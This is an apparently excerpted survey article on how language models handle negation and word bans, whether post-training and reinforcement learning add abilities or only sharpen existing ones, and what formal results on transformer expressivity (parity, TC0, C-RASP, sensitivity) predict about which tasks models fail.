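Commercial models were steadier on average. Endorsement rose from 25 to 34 percent in the American models and fell from 37 to 21 percent in the Chinese ones. But some cases changed much more than the averages did. In the robbery case, endorsement by the American models rose from 40 to 98 percent.

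The scoring exaggerated these figures. People who read a sample of responses found that 39 of the 102 scored as endorsements were not endorsements. By their coding, the models endorsed the action 34 percent of the time under "should" and 26 percent under "should not". The paper was first titled *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, but Elkins and Chun now state that they did not test whether models obey prohibitions.

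### "Do not mention X"

Instructions that forbid a word are a better test of obedience, because people do give them and it is easy to check the result. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with a natural one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. Let $P_0$ be the probability that the model would give the word if nobody had forbidden it. The chance of a violation rose with it roughly as follows:

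$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76\,P_0}}$$

This gives about 5 percent for a word the model was very unlikely to use and 45 percent for one it was certain to use. Rana observed rates of 5 percent for the least likely words and 44 percent for the most likely.

The pattern resembles the one in the capital-city questions. Among the most likely words, the instruction cut the probability of the forbidden word by 0.90 when the model obeyed and by only 0.19 when it didn't. Part of that gap follows from the definition of failure, since a model can fail only by giving the forbidden word a high probability. But the successes and failures looked alike up to about layer 21 of 28. They differed only in the last few layers, where the MLPs promoted the forbidden word more strongly in the failures and attention suppressed it less.

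These prompts were unusually hard to obey because they required exactly one English word, and only the banned word correctly names the capital of France. The model had to either break the ban or give a poor answer, so the 44 percent is not a good guide to what happens when there are other ways to reply.

Forbidding a word by name can also make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a white bear find it hard not to. In 27 percent of the failures, the instruction raised the word's probability above its level without the ban. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports a similar rebound in nine models. The rebound was strongest with semantic distractors, while repetition helped the models suppress the word. The study measured the probabilities of forbidden words, not what the models wrote, so it doesn't show how often they would have broken the rule.

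Models do much better when they have many ways to comply. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play Taboo in Italian, using 194 cards from the board game. The models had to describe a word in at most 30 words without using any of the forbidden words or others with the same root. Gemma 3 4B broke the rules in 66 percent of its descriptions when it wasn't told which words to avoid, but in only 9 percent when the prompt listed them. The same small model changed just 39 percent of its answers in Yoon and colleagues' test. The languages and tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that a model can ignore "not" in an odd question and still follow a clear prohibition most of the time.

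Negative wording can cause other mistakes too. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, told models to answer in a fixed number of words and varied only the wording of the instruction. Eleven models complied 49.5 percent of the time with "Answer using exactly eight words" and its equivalents for other numbers, 39.0 percent with "Do not use more or fewer than eight words", and 28.9 percent with "Avoid using any number of words other than eight".

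Negation alone does not seem to explain the weak results with "avoid", because the double negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" did as well as the plain version. Putting the number at the end of a positive sentence lowered scores nearly as much as using "avoid". In a comparison of nine models, the ordinary positive version scored 54.9 percent, the positive version with the number at the end scored 36.7, and the "avoid" version scored 33.8.

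Zhan and colleagues also asked the models to use a given word exactly once. When the instruction used "avoid", the share of answers that left the word out rose from 23 percent to 59 percent. The models probably took the instruction as a ban on the word, overreacting to the negative rather than missing it.

### Which negations can users rely on?

A warning in the prompt helps only a little. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, added reminders such as "Pay attention to any negation" to the true-or-false sentences of García-Ferrero and colleagues. The best overall gain was about 3 percentage points. The reminders helped more with the negated sentences that had a random word swapped in, which are true but tend to be called false by tuned models. Accuracy on them rose from 7 to 32 percent for a 2-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite, and from 19 to 30 percent for Qwen2.5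 14B. These models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers scored only the first word of each reply.

Reasoning makes a bigger difference. In the Taboo test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b kept to the rules in 72.2 percent of its descriptions with reasoning off and 97.4 percent with it on. The few violations that remained used a word with the same root as a forbidden one, never a forbidden word itself. Elkins and Chun tested two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 on four wordings. Between the most and least favourable wordings, endorsement varied by 47 percentage points in the version without reasoning and 20 in the version with it. Two of the four wordings changed more than the negation, so only some of this improvement has to do with "not".

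Many of the worst results come from models that had little or no chance to reason. Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off or down wherever they could, Zhan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 without it, and Rana's model had to answer in one word. Such results show what a model does in its first few tokens, so they are a fair guide to products that answer instantly but a poor one to models that reason before replying.

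On this evidence, models in late 2026 follow a negation most reliably when it is an explicit list of things to avoid, and when they reason first and have other good ways to answer. The evidence for this comes largely from one open model and 194 cards. In yes-or-no questions, models handle words such as "false" and "incorrect" more reliably than "not", although strong models without reasoning still get a good share of these questions wrong. Models remain unreliable at handling a single "not" in a short question when the other words are strongly associated with one answer, and at obeying a ban on the only natural answer.

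Pictures don't seem to make chatbots ignore negations more often. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer on 74 percent of the negated questions in one picture set and 69 percent in the other, both above its average. But Yoon and colleagues cite *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud et al., 2025) as evidence that models built on CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture, struggle to distinguish negated descriptions. CLIP doesn't write text, so it can't use a chain of thought.

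None of these studies tested the same commercial model on the capital-city questions with reasoning on and off, though that comparison would settle the most about chatbots.

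## Does post-training remove a weakness or only cover it?

Chatbots mostly avoid words they are told not to use, but they often give the usual answer to a question even when asked for a different one. Researchers explain this uneven progress in two ways.

On one view, pretraining gives a model nearly all its abilities, and post-training makes it use the right ones more often. When people report a failure, developers add examples of the right behaviour, and the model stops failing on prompts that resemble them. The weakness stays in the weights and comes back on unfamiliar prompts. On the other view, post-training is more training, and it can teach a model procedures that the base model didn't have and that also work on prompts unlike the training examples.

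Both views predict that well-known failures will disappear. They disagree about failures that nobody has reported yet, and those matter most to a forecast.

### The claim that alignment is superficial

*LIMA* (2023), a study of how little data it takes to turn a base model into an assistant, called the first view the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. The researchers collected 1,000 varied prompts with responses in one consistent style for training, and another 300 prompts for testing.

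*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* lists three kinds of support for the hypothesis. Researchers have adapted base models to complex tasks by training them on a few examples, by changing only a few of their weights, and by prompting them well. But the hypothesis was stated without definitions of "knowledge" or "capabilities", so its supporters and critics could easily mean different things by those words.

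A little post-training may have a large effect, but that doesn't show that more would add nothing. Developers now use far more than 1,000 examples. Olmo 3's post-training, for instance, used 45 billion tokens.

### Does reinforcement learning widen what a model can solve?

By 2025 the argument had moved to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If the model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it within $k$ tries is

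$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, but the chance falls to 2.5 percent if it solves the problem once in 10,000 tries.

Post-training can raise a model's average chance of solving a problem in one try but lower its average chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10 percent of tries and problem B on 1 percent, and post-training changes these rates to 60 percent and zero. The average chance rises from 5.5 to 30 percent for one try, but falls from 96 to 50 percent for 256 tries.

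Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern in real models. In one experiment, they trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved on one try (%) | Solved within 256 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
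| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The researchers also looked at which problems the models solved. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among the base model's 23. In a run of 51 coding problems, another trained model solved one that its starting model had missed and failed four that the starting model had solved. The researchers also read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics questions that it got right. They found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' successes.

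Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets an upper bound on what this kind of training can achieve. They did not extend this conclusion to all post-training. In distillation, a model learns from reasoning written by a stronger model, and a model trained this way did better than its base model at every number of tries.

One success in 256 tries is also a generous standard for saying that a model has an ability. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Someone who asks the model once cares mainly that its success rate rose from 10 percent to 28 percent.

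### Longer training, teachers and partial credit

One reply was that the training had been too short. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL, a project that trained a model for much longer and reported progress on letter puzzles that the base model did badly on.

More recent tests of ProRL had mixed results. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested it on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 tries at each and ample room for long answers. It solved 72 percent on one try, compared with 60 percent for its base model, but over 128 tries it scored 2.1 points lower than the base model. Another model with 1.5 billion weights showed the same pattern. Two models with 7 billion weights showed no reliable loss.

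Yang also found that some of the original evidence was weaker than it looked. Only one of four trained models that Yue and colleagues had relied on fell reliably behind its base model, and that result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. There may still have been losses, because small ones take thousands of problems to detect. In a larger experiment with 3,000 problems and up to 4,096 tries at each, four versions trained with reinforcement learning all fell behind their base model at around 200 tries and stayed behind. A version that learned from worked examples stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

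The reason for the losses complicates the idea that reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model can already do. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 tries. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Hard problems became easier on average, and the losses came from 2 to 3 percent of problems, on which the trained model settled on one wrong answer and repeated it. Training therefore improved most of the model's weak methods and destroyed a few, which doesn't show that it can't add new ones.

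Plain reinforcement learning does have trouble getting started on problems that the model never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show why in a common version of the method. It scores each response by how far its reward $r_i$ is from the average $\bar r$ of its group, divided by the spread of the rewards $\sigma_r$:

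$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If all 16 responses to a problem fail, every reward is 0 and so is the average, so every $A_i$ is 0 and the problem has no effect on the weights. For a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 tries, all 16 responses fail in more than 99.8 percent of groups.

Cai and colleagues got around this by using a teacher's worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they picked 10 problems that the model needed slightly more than 32 tries to solve and 10 that were slightly too hard for it to solve in 256. They trained the model on solutions to those 20 problems and then ran reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points under ordinary reinforcement learning.

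Sun and colleagues trained a model without a teacher, using a small programming language that they adapted from an old computer game about sorting robots and that no model could have seen. In one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B had to write a program that accepts a robot only if its colored tape contains a given pattern. It failed all 100 test puzzles with 128 tries at each, and training that rewarded only complete solutions didn't help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, which helped a little before progress stalled. Next, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 percent of the model's programs were correct. Then its success rate rose sharply, and it eventually solved the whole family.

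This is the best evidence for the second view, since the original model showed no sign of the ability in 12,800 tries. But in another test, on programs that simulate bouncing balls, what the models learned through reinforcement learning carried over well to harder versions and new combinations of familiar features, and poorly to cases that needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025), a similar study in mathematics, found tighter limits. Models often scored over 69 percent on the separate skills they had practised, but they usually failed when a problem needed two of those skills together, and they stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

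Researchers still disagree about when reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that it can if the model already has the separate skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that having the separate skills wasn't enough. Reinforcement learning extended the model's ability to problems with three to five parts if earlier supervised training had included two-part problems, but otherwise brought no improvement. A controlled study from Carnegie Mellon University, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), found that reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were hard for the model but within its reach.

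So each view describes some kinds of training well. Reinforcement learning alone mostly improves methods the model already uses occasionally. Post-training as a whole can do more, because developers can add worked examples, partial credit or easier problems until the model starts to succeed. We can therefore reject any forecast that treats the base model's failures as permanent.

### A weakness that fine-tuning removed, and one that it didn't

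Pass@k is of little use for testing negation, because someone guessing at a true-or-false question 256 times is almost sure to be right at least once. Studies of simpler tasks offer a better way to tell whether post-training removed a weakness or only covered it.

In *Born a Transformer* (2025), Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues gave models a string of characters and asked which character came just before or just after a given one. In the string "c8r5r5r3r6r0", for example, the first "r" has 8 before it and 5 after it, and the last "r" has 6 before it and 0 after it. They also had models copy strings forwards and backwards.

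The paper compares its results with a theory about which tasks a transformer can learn on short strings and still do on longer ones. According to the theory, looking left is no harder than looking right, and neither is copying backwards harder than copying forwards. The theory also predicts that transformers should fail on longer strings when finding the last of several occurrences or copying strings with repeated characters.

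Contrary to the first prediction, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion weights were always better at looking right than left. The gap was smaller in the instruction-tuned versions, but it remained. Ordinary text gives a model much more practice at continuing a passage than at working out what came before it. The researchers therefore suspected that pretraining had produced strong induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a token, and weaker "anti-induction" heads, which copy what preceded it.

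They then fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights on each task, using strings of up to 100 characters, and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. The gap between left and right largely disappeared, and accuracy was perfect on all six tasks that were learnable according to the theory. Training the model to copy backwards also strengthened its anti-induction heads. Disabling those heads reduced accuracy to zero, while disabling the induction heads made no difference.

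On the other four tasks, the fine-tuned model did worse on the longer strings, as the theory predicted. Larger models showed the same weakness in a more natural setting. When Llama and Qwen models copied about 500 tokens of scrambled Latin filler text, their errors almost always began at tokens that had appeared earlier with a different continuation. This was also true of the instruction-tuned versions.

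Fine-tuning removed a weakness that came from pretraining, but its solution to a weakness that came from the design worked only at lengths used in training. The researchers fine-tuned only one old and fairly small model, and they point out that very long training texts might make the remaining limit unimportant in practice. Even so, the experiment shows that to be more than a patch, a fix has to work on inputs outside the training range, and the circuit responsible has to change in a way that explains the improvement. General instruction tuning had done neither for the gap between left and right, probably because few instructions require a model to read backwards.

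### Applying the test to negation

For negation, the equivalent of a longer string is a new wording or a new subject. Narrowly trained models often fail on new wordings. Vicuna, for example, learned one form of negation almost perfectly but then got only 35 percent right on another. Developers train their chatbots on far more varied text, but outsiders can't easily tell which wordings are new to a commercial model, because the tuning data may overlap with the tests.

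Results on new subjects are more encouraging, but mixed. The method Yoon and colleagues used on Gemma carried over from facts to pictures and invented people. In document search, *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) reports that training on artificial examples of negation improved searches involving negation but worsened ordinary ones. A change that worsens performance elsewhere may still be real, but it suggests that the system has learned a new behavior without learning when to apply it.

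*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) comes closest to comparing the same models before and after post-training. Laubrock asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether statements with and without negation were true, and also trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the right answer from a model's internal vectors.

In every model, base or post-trained, the probes could distinguish true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly. Several base models nevertheless did not use this information in their answers, and post-training repaired this. To locate the repair, Laubrock copied internal vectors between the base and post-trained versions of a model. From the middle layers on, the repair was in the vectors for the words after the statement, where the model uses what it has read to produce an answer. In earlier layers, the vectors for the statement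 itself also contributed, and they contributed a lot in one of the four models tested this way.

These results support the first view on where the ability came from. The base models already represented what they needed, and post-training mainly taught them to use it. The information that probes found in the base models began to guide the answers after a stage of training that is short compared with pretraining. This is stronger evidence than probe accuracy alone, because a probe can pick up information that the model has no way of using. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) found something similar in mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised OLMo 2 1B's accuracy from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, but probes for errors in reasoning became no more accurate.

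However, post-training may remove a weakness even if it only teaches a model to use information it already represents. The weakness is gone if the model can then use that information for any statement, but another of Laubrock's experiments gives reason for caution about whether it can. The experiment added 2,000 news texts to a model's training data, each correctly labelled as written by a person or an AI. The model became better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its judgments of chat messages reversed, so that it tended to rate the human ones as more likely to come from an AI. Testing only on texts like the training examples would have made the fix look general.

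Circuit inspection is still incomplete. Zhou and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning and Yoon and colleagues examined it afterwards, but they used different prompts and methods, so their findings can't be compared directly.

Such a comparison would show whether tuning weakens the shortcut heads, whose bias towards familiar word pairs seems to date from early in pretraining. If it does, it removes a cause of the errors. If the bias stays as strong and other parts of the network merely outweigh it, the error could return whenever the association is strong enough. Yoon and colleagues found that models ignore "not" more often when they are confident of the original answer, as one would expect if the bias were only outweighed. But a correction that was too weak to begin with would have the same effect.

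### Why this matters for forecasts

Suppose a model mishandles negation in 1,000 kinds of sentence, critics publish examples of 50 of them, and developers train the model on those examples. The model now handles every published example, so the critics look wrong. But if the training doesn't carry over to the other 950 kinds, a random sample of all 1,000 would show an improvement of only about 5 percentage points. An argument from architecture can therefore still be right about a class of sentences after the model has learned to handle every example anyone has cited.

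The patching that this objection describes does happen. In the string experiments, the fine-tuned GPT-2 would have passed a test of finding the last occurrence of a character in strings of up to 100 characters. Training on strings of up to 200 would probably have moved the point of failure without removing it. Here a theory had specified the class in advance, and the failures fell within it.

For negation, nobody has a comparable theory. The models' internal vectors contain the information they need, and targeted training improves answers on subjects it didn't cover. If failures persist on new wordings, overly narrow training is the likelier cause. A critic could then correctly predict that chatbots will keep making mistakes with "not" but wrongly blame the transformer. Broader training could end mistakes caused by narrow training at any time, but it wouldn't remove a limit in the design.

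The objection can also make a forecast impossible to refute. Someone who responds to every repaired example by pointing to another that still fails can keep doing so as long as models make mistakes. To make a prediction that others can check, they would have to describe the class of examples beforehand and say how often a future model will fail on it. Others could then write new examples after the model's release and count the failures.

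## Do the formal limits of transformers predict which tasks models fail?

Nobody has a theory that predicts which sentences with "not" a model will get wrong, but theorists have proved results that predict failures on some simpler tasks. Most of these results concern a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers, with inputs of any length. They make different assumptions about how attention works and how precisely the model can calculate, and these assumptions determine which tasks are provably impossible.

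### A chain of negations

A statement can contain several negations, as in "It is not true that it is not true that a robin is a bird". Let $y$ be 1 if the innermost statement is true and 0 if it is false, and let $k$ be the number of negations. Each negation reverses the truth value, so the whole sentence is true exactly when $y + k$ is odd. Hahn (2019) pointed out in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that evaluating a long chain of negations amounts to computing parity.

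With one "not" there are only two bits, so the two-unit circuit is enough. The zigzag that computes parity needs one MLP unit for each bit, so a network of fixed size will run out of units on a long enough chain. But even the four-layer networks that Altabaa and colleagues trained on parity have 1,024 units in each MLP, and people rarely nest more than two or three negations.

A limit on very long chains therefore can't explain why GPT-5.6 Luna so often gave the same answer to a question and its negation in the tests by Yoon and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues also found components in base models that process a single "not" correctly, so the architecture evidently allows this.

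### What Hahn proved

Hahn studied parity and a task with two types of brackets, in which the model must tell whether every bracket in a string like "([])" closes properly. Theorists use the bracket task as a simple stand-in for nested clauses.

Hahn's stronger result concerns hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. For any such transformer, Hahn shows how to fix a small fraction of the input symbols at values that attract the first layer's heads, so that each head can depend on only a few of the remaining symbols. Repeating this for every layer leaves an output that depends on a limited number of free symbols, however long the input is. A long enough string therefore has a free bit that doesn't affect the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity, so the transformer must be wrong about one of the two strings.

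This argument doesn't apply to tasks where a single symbol can determine the answer. To check that a string contains no zeros, a head only has to look for a zero. A hard-attention transformer can likewise detect whether a text contains the word "not", but it can't tell whether a very long text contains the word an odd number of times.

Real models use soft attention, which spreads a head's weight over many positions, and Hahn's result for soft attention is weaker. If no attention score can exceed a bound $A$, no position gets more than about $e^{2A}/n$ of the weight in an input of $n$ symbols. Changing one symbol then shifts the output by an amount proportional to $1/n$. For example, changing one bit in a string of 1,000 can raise the share of ones from 0.500 to 0.501, but it also changes the parity. As strings get longer, a model whose weights stay the same size can no longer be confident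 in either answer. It might still give the right answer a very slightly higher probability every time. Hahn could not rule this out, because a proof as strong as the one for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

Hahn cautioned that the results "need not constitute conclusive evidence for practical limitations" of real systems, because for any maximum input length, a transformer with enough heads and layers, or large enough weights, can solve every shorter input.

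The limit for brackets largely disappears if nesting has a maximum depth. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) gives a hard-attention network with $D + 1$ layers that recognizes strings nested up to $D$ levels deep. With soft attention, two layers are enough to generate such strings, whatever $D$ is. Processing human language may not require more than this, since people also struggle with deeply nested clauses, as Hahn noted.

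### A ceiling that depends on precision

Later theorists compared transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. AC0 is the class of tasks that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can do when the depth is the same for all input lengths and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Parity and majority (deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros) are both in TC0 but not in AC0.

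Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. An attention head mainly averages $n$ numbers, which majority gates can do in a fixed number of steps. Since the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the whole circuit. If the precision is fixed instead, the upper bound drops to AC0, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in their survey. The table shows how much the results depend on these choices. Its last row is a positive result about a programming language called C-RASP.

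| Result | Attention | Precision | Parity at any length | Majority at any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-attention limit | One position per head | Unlimited | Impossible | Impossible |
| AC0 limit | Soft | Fixed | Impossible | Impossible |
| TC0 limit | Soft | Grows with the logarithm of the length | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| C-RASP | Soft, spread evenly | Enough to compare counts | No program | Program exists |

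Parity falls within TC0 because a circuit can test all the odd numbers at once. For each odd number $k$, it checks whether the string has exactly $k$ ones by testing for at least $k$ and at most $k$, and it answers "odd" if any check succeeds. The depth is the same for 8 bits as for 8,000. So the TC0 theorem doesn't predict that a transformer will fail on chains of negations, even very long ones.

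The theorem may matter more for statements that nest "and" and "or" as well as "not". Theorists widely believe that evaluating all such formulas is beyond TC0, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and Sabharwal list tasks that these transformers can't do, in most cases only if an unproved conjecture is true. The tasks include solving systems of linear equations, deciding whether a given grammar can produce a given sentence, and some kinds of planning. Each limit applies only to large enough inputs, and the proof doesn't cover a model that reads its own output.

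Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the limit comes from parallelism. A transformer works on all positions at once, which makes it quick to train on large amounts of text but leaves few steps that can build on one another. If they are right, any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits, even if it replaces attention with something else.

Real models calculate with a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, so strictly speaking the AC0 row applies to them. But limited precision prevents them from comparing two counts, as majority requires, only when the input is so long that one symbol's share of the total is too small to register.

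### Programs that count

An upper limit like TC0 identifies some tasks that transformers can't do, but it doesn't establish that they can do the rest. In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) identify tasks that transformers can do. They designed a programming language, C-RASP, in which every program can be translated into weights for a soft-attention transformer that works on inputs of any length.

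The main operation in C-RASP is counting how many positions so far meet some condition. Programs can also add, subtract and compare counts. To check whether a string with one type of bracket is balanced, a program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. Here is what it computes for "())(".

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
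| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| More closing than opening? | No | No | Yes | No |

The program accepts a string if the two counts are equal at the end and the last row never contains a "yes". It rejects this string because the last row has a "yes" at position 3. A transformer can do the same because an attention head that spreads its weight evenly computes the share of positions that meet a condition. Comparing two shares of the same total gives the same result as comparing the counts.

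C-RASP can't express parity because it has no way to test whether a count is odd. It also lacks the kind of attention that finds a position by its content. Altabaa and colleagues proved that without it, C-RASP programs for one family of lookup tasks have to grow exponentially in size, while a single ordinary attention head can solve the same tasks with modest growth.

A transformer may be able to do a task even if the task has no C-RASP program. Yang and Chiang proved that transformers with fixed precision can be translated into C-RASP, but their proof doesn't cover transformers whose precision grows with the input.

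### Possible but hard to learn

All of these results concern expressivity. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, asked instead why transformers have trouble learning parity when suitable weights exist. Their explanation uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits in a typical string that would change the answer if flipped:

$$as_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{x} \#\{\, i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i}) \,\}$$

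The sum runs over all strings $x$ of $n$ bits, and $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped.

In a string of three bits, flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity has an average sensitivity of 3. For majority, flipping either of the ones in 110 changes the answer, but flipping the zero doesn't, and no single flip changes the answer for 111. The average over all eight strings is 1.5. The gap widens with length, because a single flip can change the majority only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal. At 101 bits, the average is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority. For $n$ bits, it is $n$ for parity and on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ for majority.

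Transformers can get around Hahn's $1/n$ limit through layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each vector. When the entries of a vector are nearly equal, this step divides by a very small number, which magnifies the tiny differences between them. According to Hahn and Rofin, David Chiang and Peter Cholak used this in 2022 to construct weights that compute parity, but found that training did not produce those weights.

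Hahn and Rofin proved that this method makes the weights fragile. On long inputs, a tiny random change to the weights alters the output by an amount at least roughly proportional to $as_n/n$. This ratio is 1 for parity at every input length, but it shrinks towards zero for majority as inputs get longer, so the theorem doesn't imply that the weights for majority are fragile. Weights that compute parity on long strings therefore have almost no nearby weights that do nearly as well and could guide training towards them. Even if training gets close, the small remaining error will cause failures on longer strings.

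Their experiments fit the theory. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs for each length and task. For parity, the trained networks became steadily more fragile as the strings got longer, while for majority and two simpler tasks their fragility was far lower and hardly rose.

However, in dozens of Hahn and Rofin's training runs, the models did learn parity on strings of 25 bits, whereas the networks that Altabaa and colleagues trained couldn't learn it even on strings of eight. The two teams used different types of attention, position encodings and training schedules. The theorem concerns very long inputs, so it doesn't explain why one set-up failed at eight bits when another didn't. Hahn and Rofin also note that their proof is about the weights, not the training process.

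Evaluating a long chain of negations is as sensitive as a task can be, because adding or removing any "not" reverses the answer. But whether a sentence with one "not" is true usually depends on a few words, and transformers tend to learn functions of a few inputs well.

### Seven theories and 19 tasks

By 2026, then, several theories made conflicting predictions about the same tasks. In October, Altabaa and colleagues compared seven of them with what models actually did. Besides AC0, TC0, C-RASP and sensitivity, they included:

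- Star-free languages, the tasks that hard attention can do when each position sees only earlier ones.
- MPC, which treats positions as computers that exchange messages in rounds.
- BAPO, which measures how much information has to pass from the first part of an input to the rest.

The 19 tasks included majority, parity, binary addition, brackets, reading the symbol at a given position, and finding edges and paths in a graph. For each theory and task, the researchers worked out whether the task was easy or hard under that theory, adding proofs where none existed. They didn't apply sensitivity to every task, because it covers only yes-or-no functions of bits.

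They then ran three experiments. In one, they trained a four-layer transformer on each task at lengths from 8 to 256 and tested it at the same length. In another, they trained models on lengths up to 32 and tested them on lengths up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and position encoding. In the third, they gave the tasks to five pretrained models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), with three solved examples and reasoning off. None of these five is among the strongest models of late 2026.

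A task counted as easy if at least one run or model solved it at the greatest length, which was 128 for the pretrained models. For most tasks, solving it meant scoring at least 90 percent of the way from chance to perfect. The table shows how many tasks each theory got right. The bottom row is a baseline that always predicts "hard".

| Theory | Small models, same length (19 tasks) | Small models, longer inputs (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
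|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 11 | 10 | 15 |

For small models, C-RASP was clearly better than the baseline. Most of its correct predictions were that models would fail, even though Yang and Chiang designed it to establish what transformers can do. TC0 did slightly worse than the baseline in both experiments with small models.

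Altabaa and colleagues concluded that the theories were much more accurate when they predicted that a task would be hard than when they predicted it would be easy. The combined predictions of all seven theories support this conclusion.

| Experiment | "Hard" predictions that were right | "Easy" predictions that were right | Tasks that were actually hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, same length | 34 of 40 | 47 of 83 | 11 of 19 |
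| Small models, longer inputs | 27 of 34 | 33 of 68 | 10 of 16 |
| Pretrained models | 38 of 40 | 11 of 69 | 15 of 17 |

Part of the difference arises because most of the chosen tasks turned out to be hard. But in the experiments with small models, "hard" predictions were right 85 and 79 percent of the time, while random "hard" predictions would have been right about 60 percent of the time.

The comparison is also a little unfair to some of the theories. The theorem doesn't rule out a transformer doing a task in TC0, but that doesn't prove a transformer can do it. Counting such tasks as predicted to be "easy" makes TC0 look like a worse predictor than it is. Only two tasks were classed as hard under TC0, both asking whether a path connects two points in a graph, and models failed both in all three experiments.

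### Right for the wrong reason

A correct prediction doesn't show that the theory has found the cause. For example, the argument that the path tasks are beyond TC0 relies on an unproved conjecture and applies to graphs that grow without limit. But small transformers already failed on graphs with eight points, so something else must have caused those failures.

Parity is similar. It counts as hard under the star-free, AC0 and C-RASP accounts because no setting of the weights in their idealized models computes it at every length. But the trained networks couldn't fit their eight-bit training examples, although weights that compute parity at that length are easy to write down. Altabaa and colleagues think the sensitivity account comes closest to the real mechanism because it concerns learning.

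C-RASP and star-free also correctly predicted that small transformers would fail to tell whether a graph contains a given edge. However, the same kind of network learned to do this at all but one length when the question came first and training marked every edge, so its design did not cause the failure.

The theories also made some wrong predictions. Star-free, AC0 and BAPO assume hard attention and so class majority as hard, but small transformers learned it at every length, and some trained on at most 32 bits still solved it at 256. Only C-RASP predicted that transformers would fail to find the symbol that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, which is what an induction head does. Small transformers learned this as well. They could do it twice in a row only on strings of eight symbols, although every applicable theory except C-RASP classed that task as easy.

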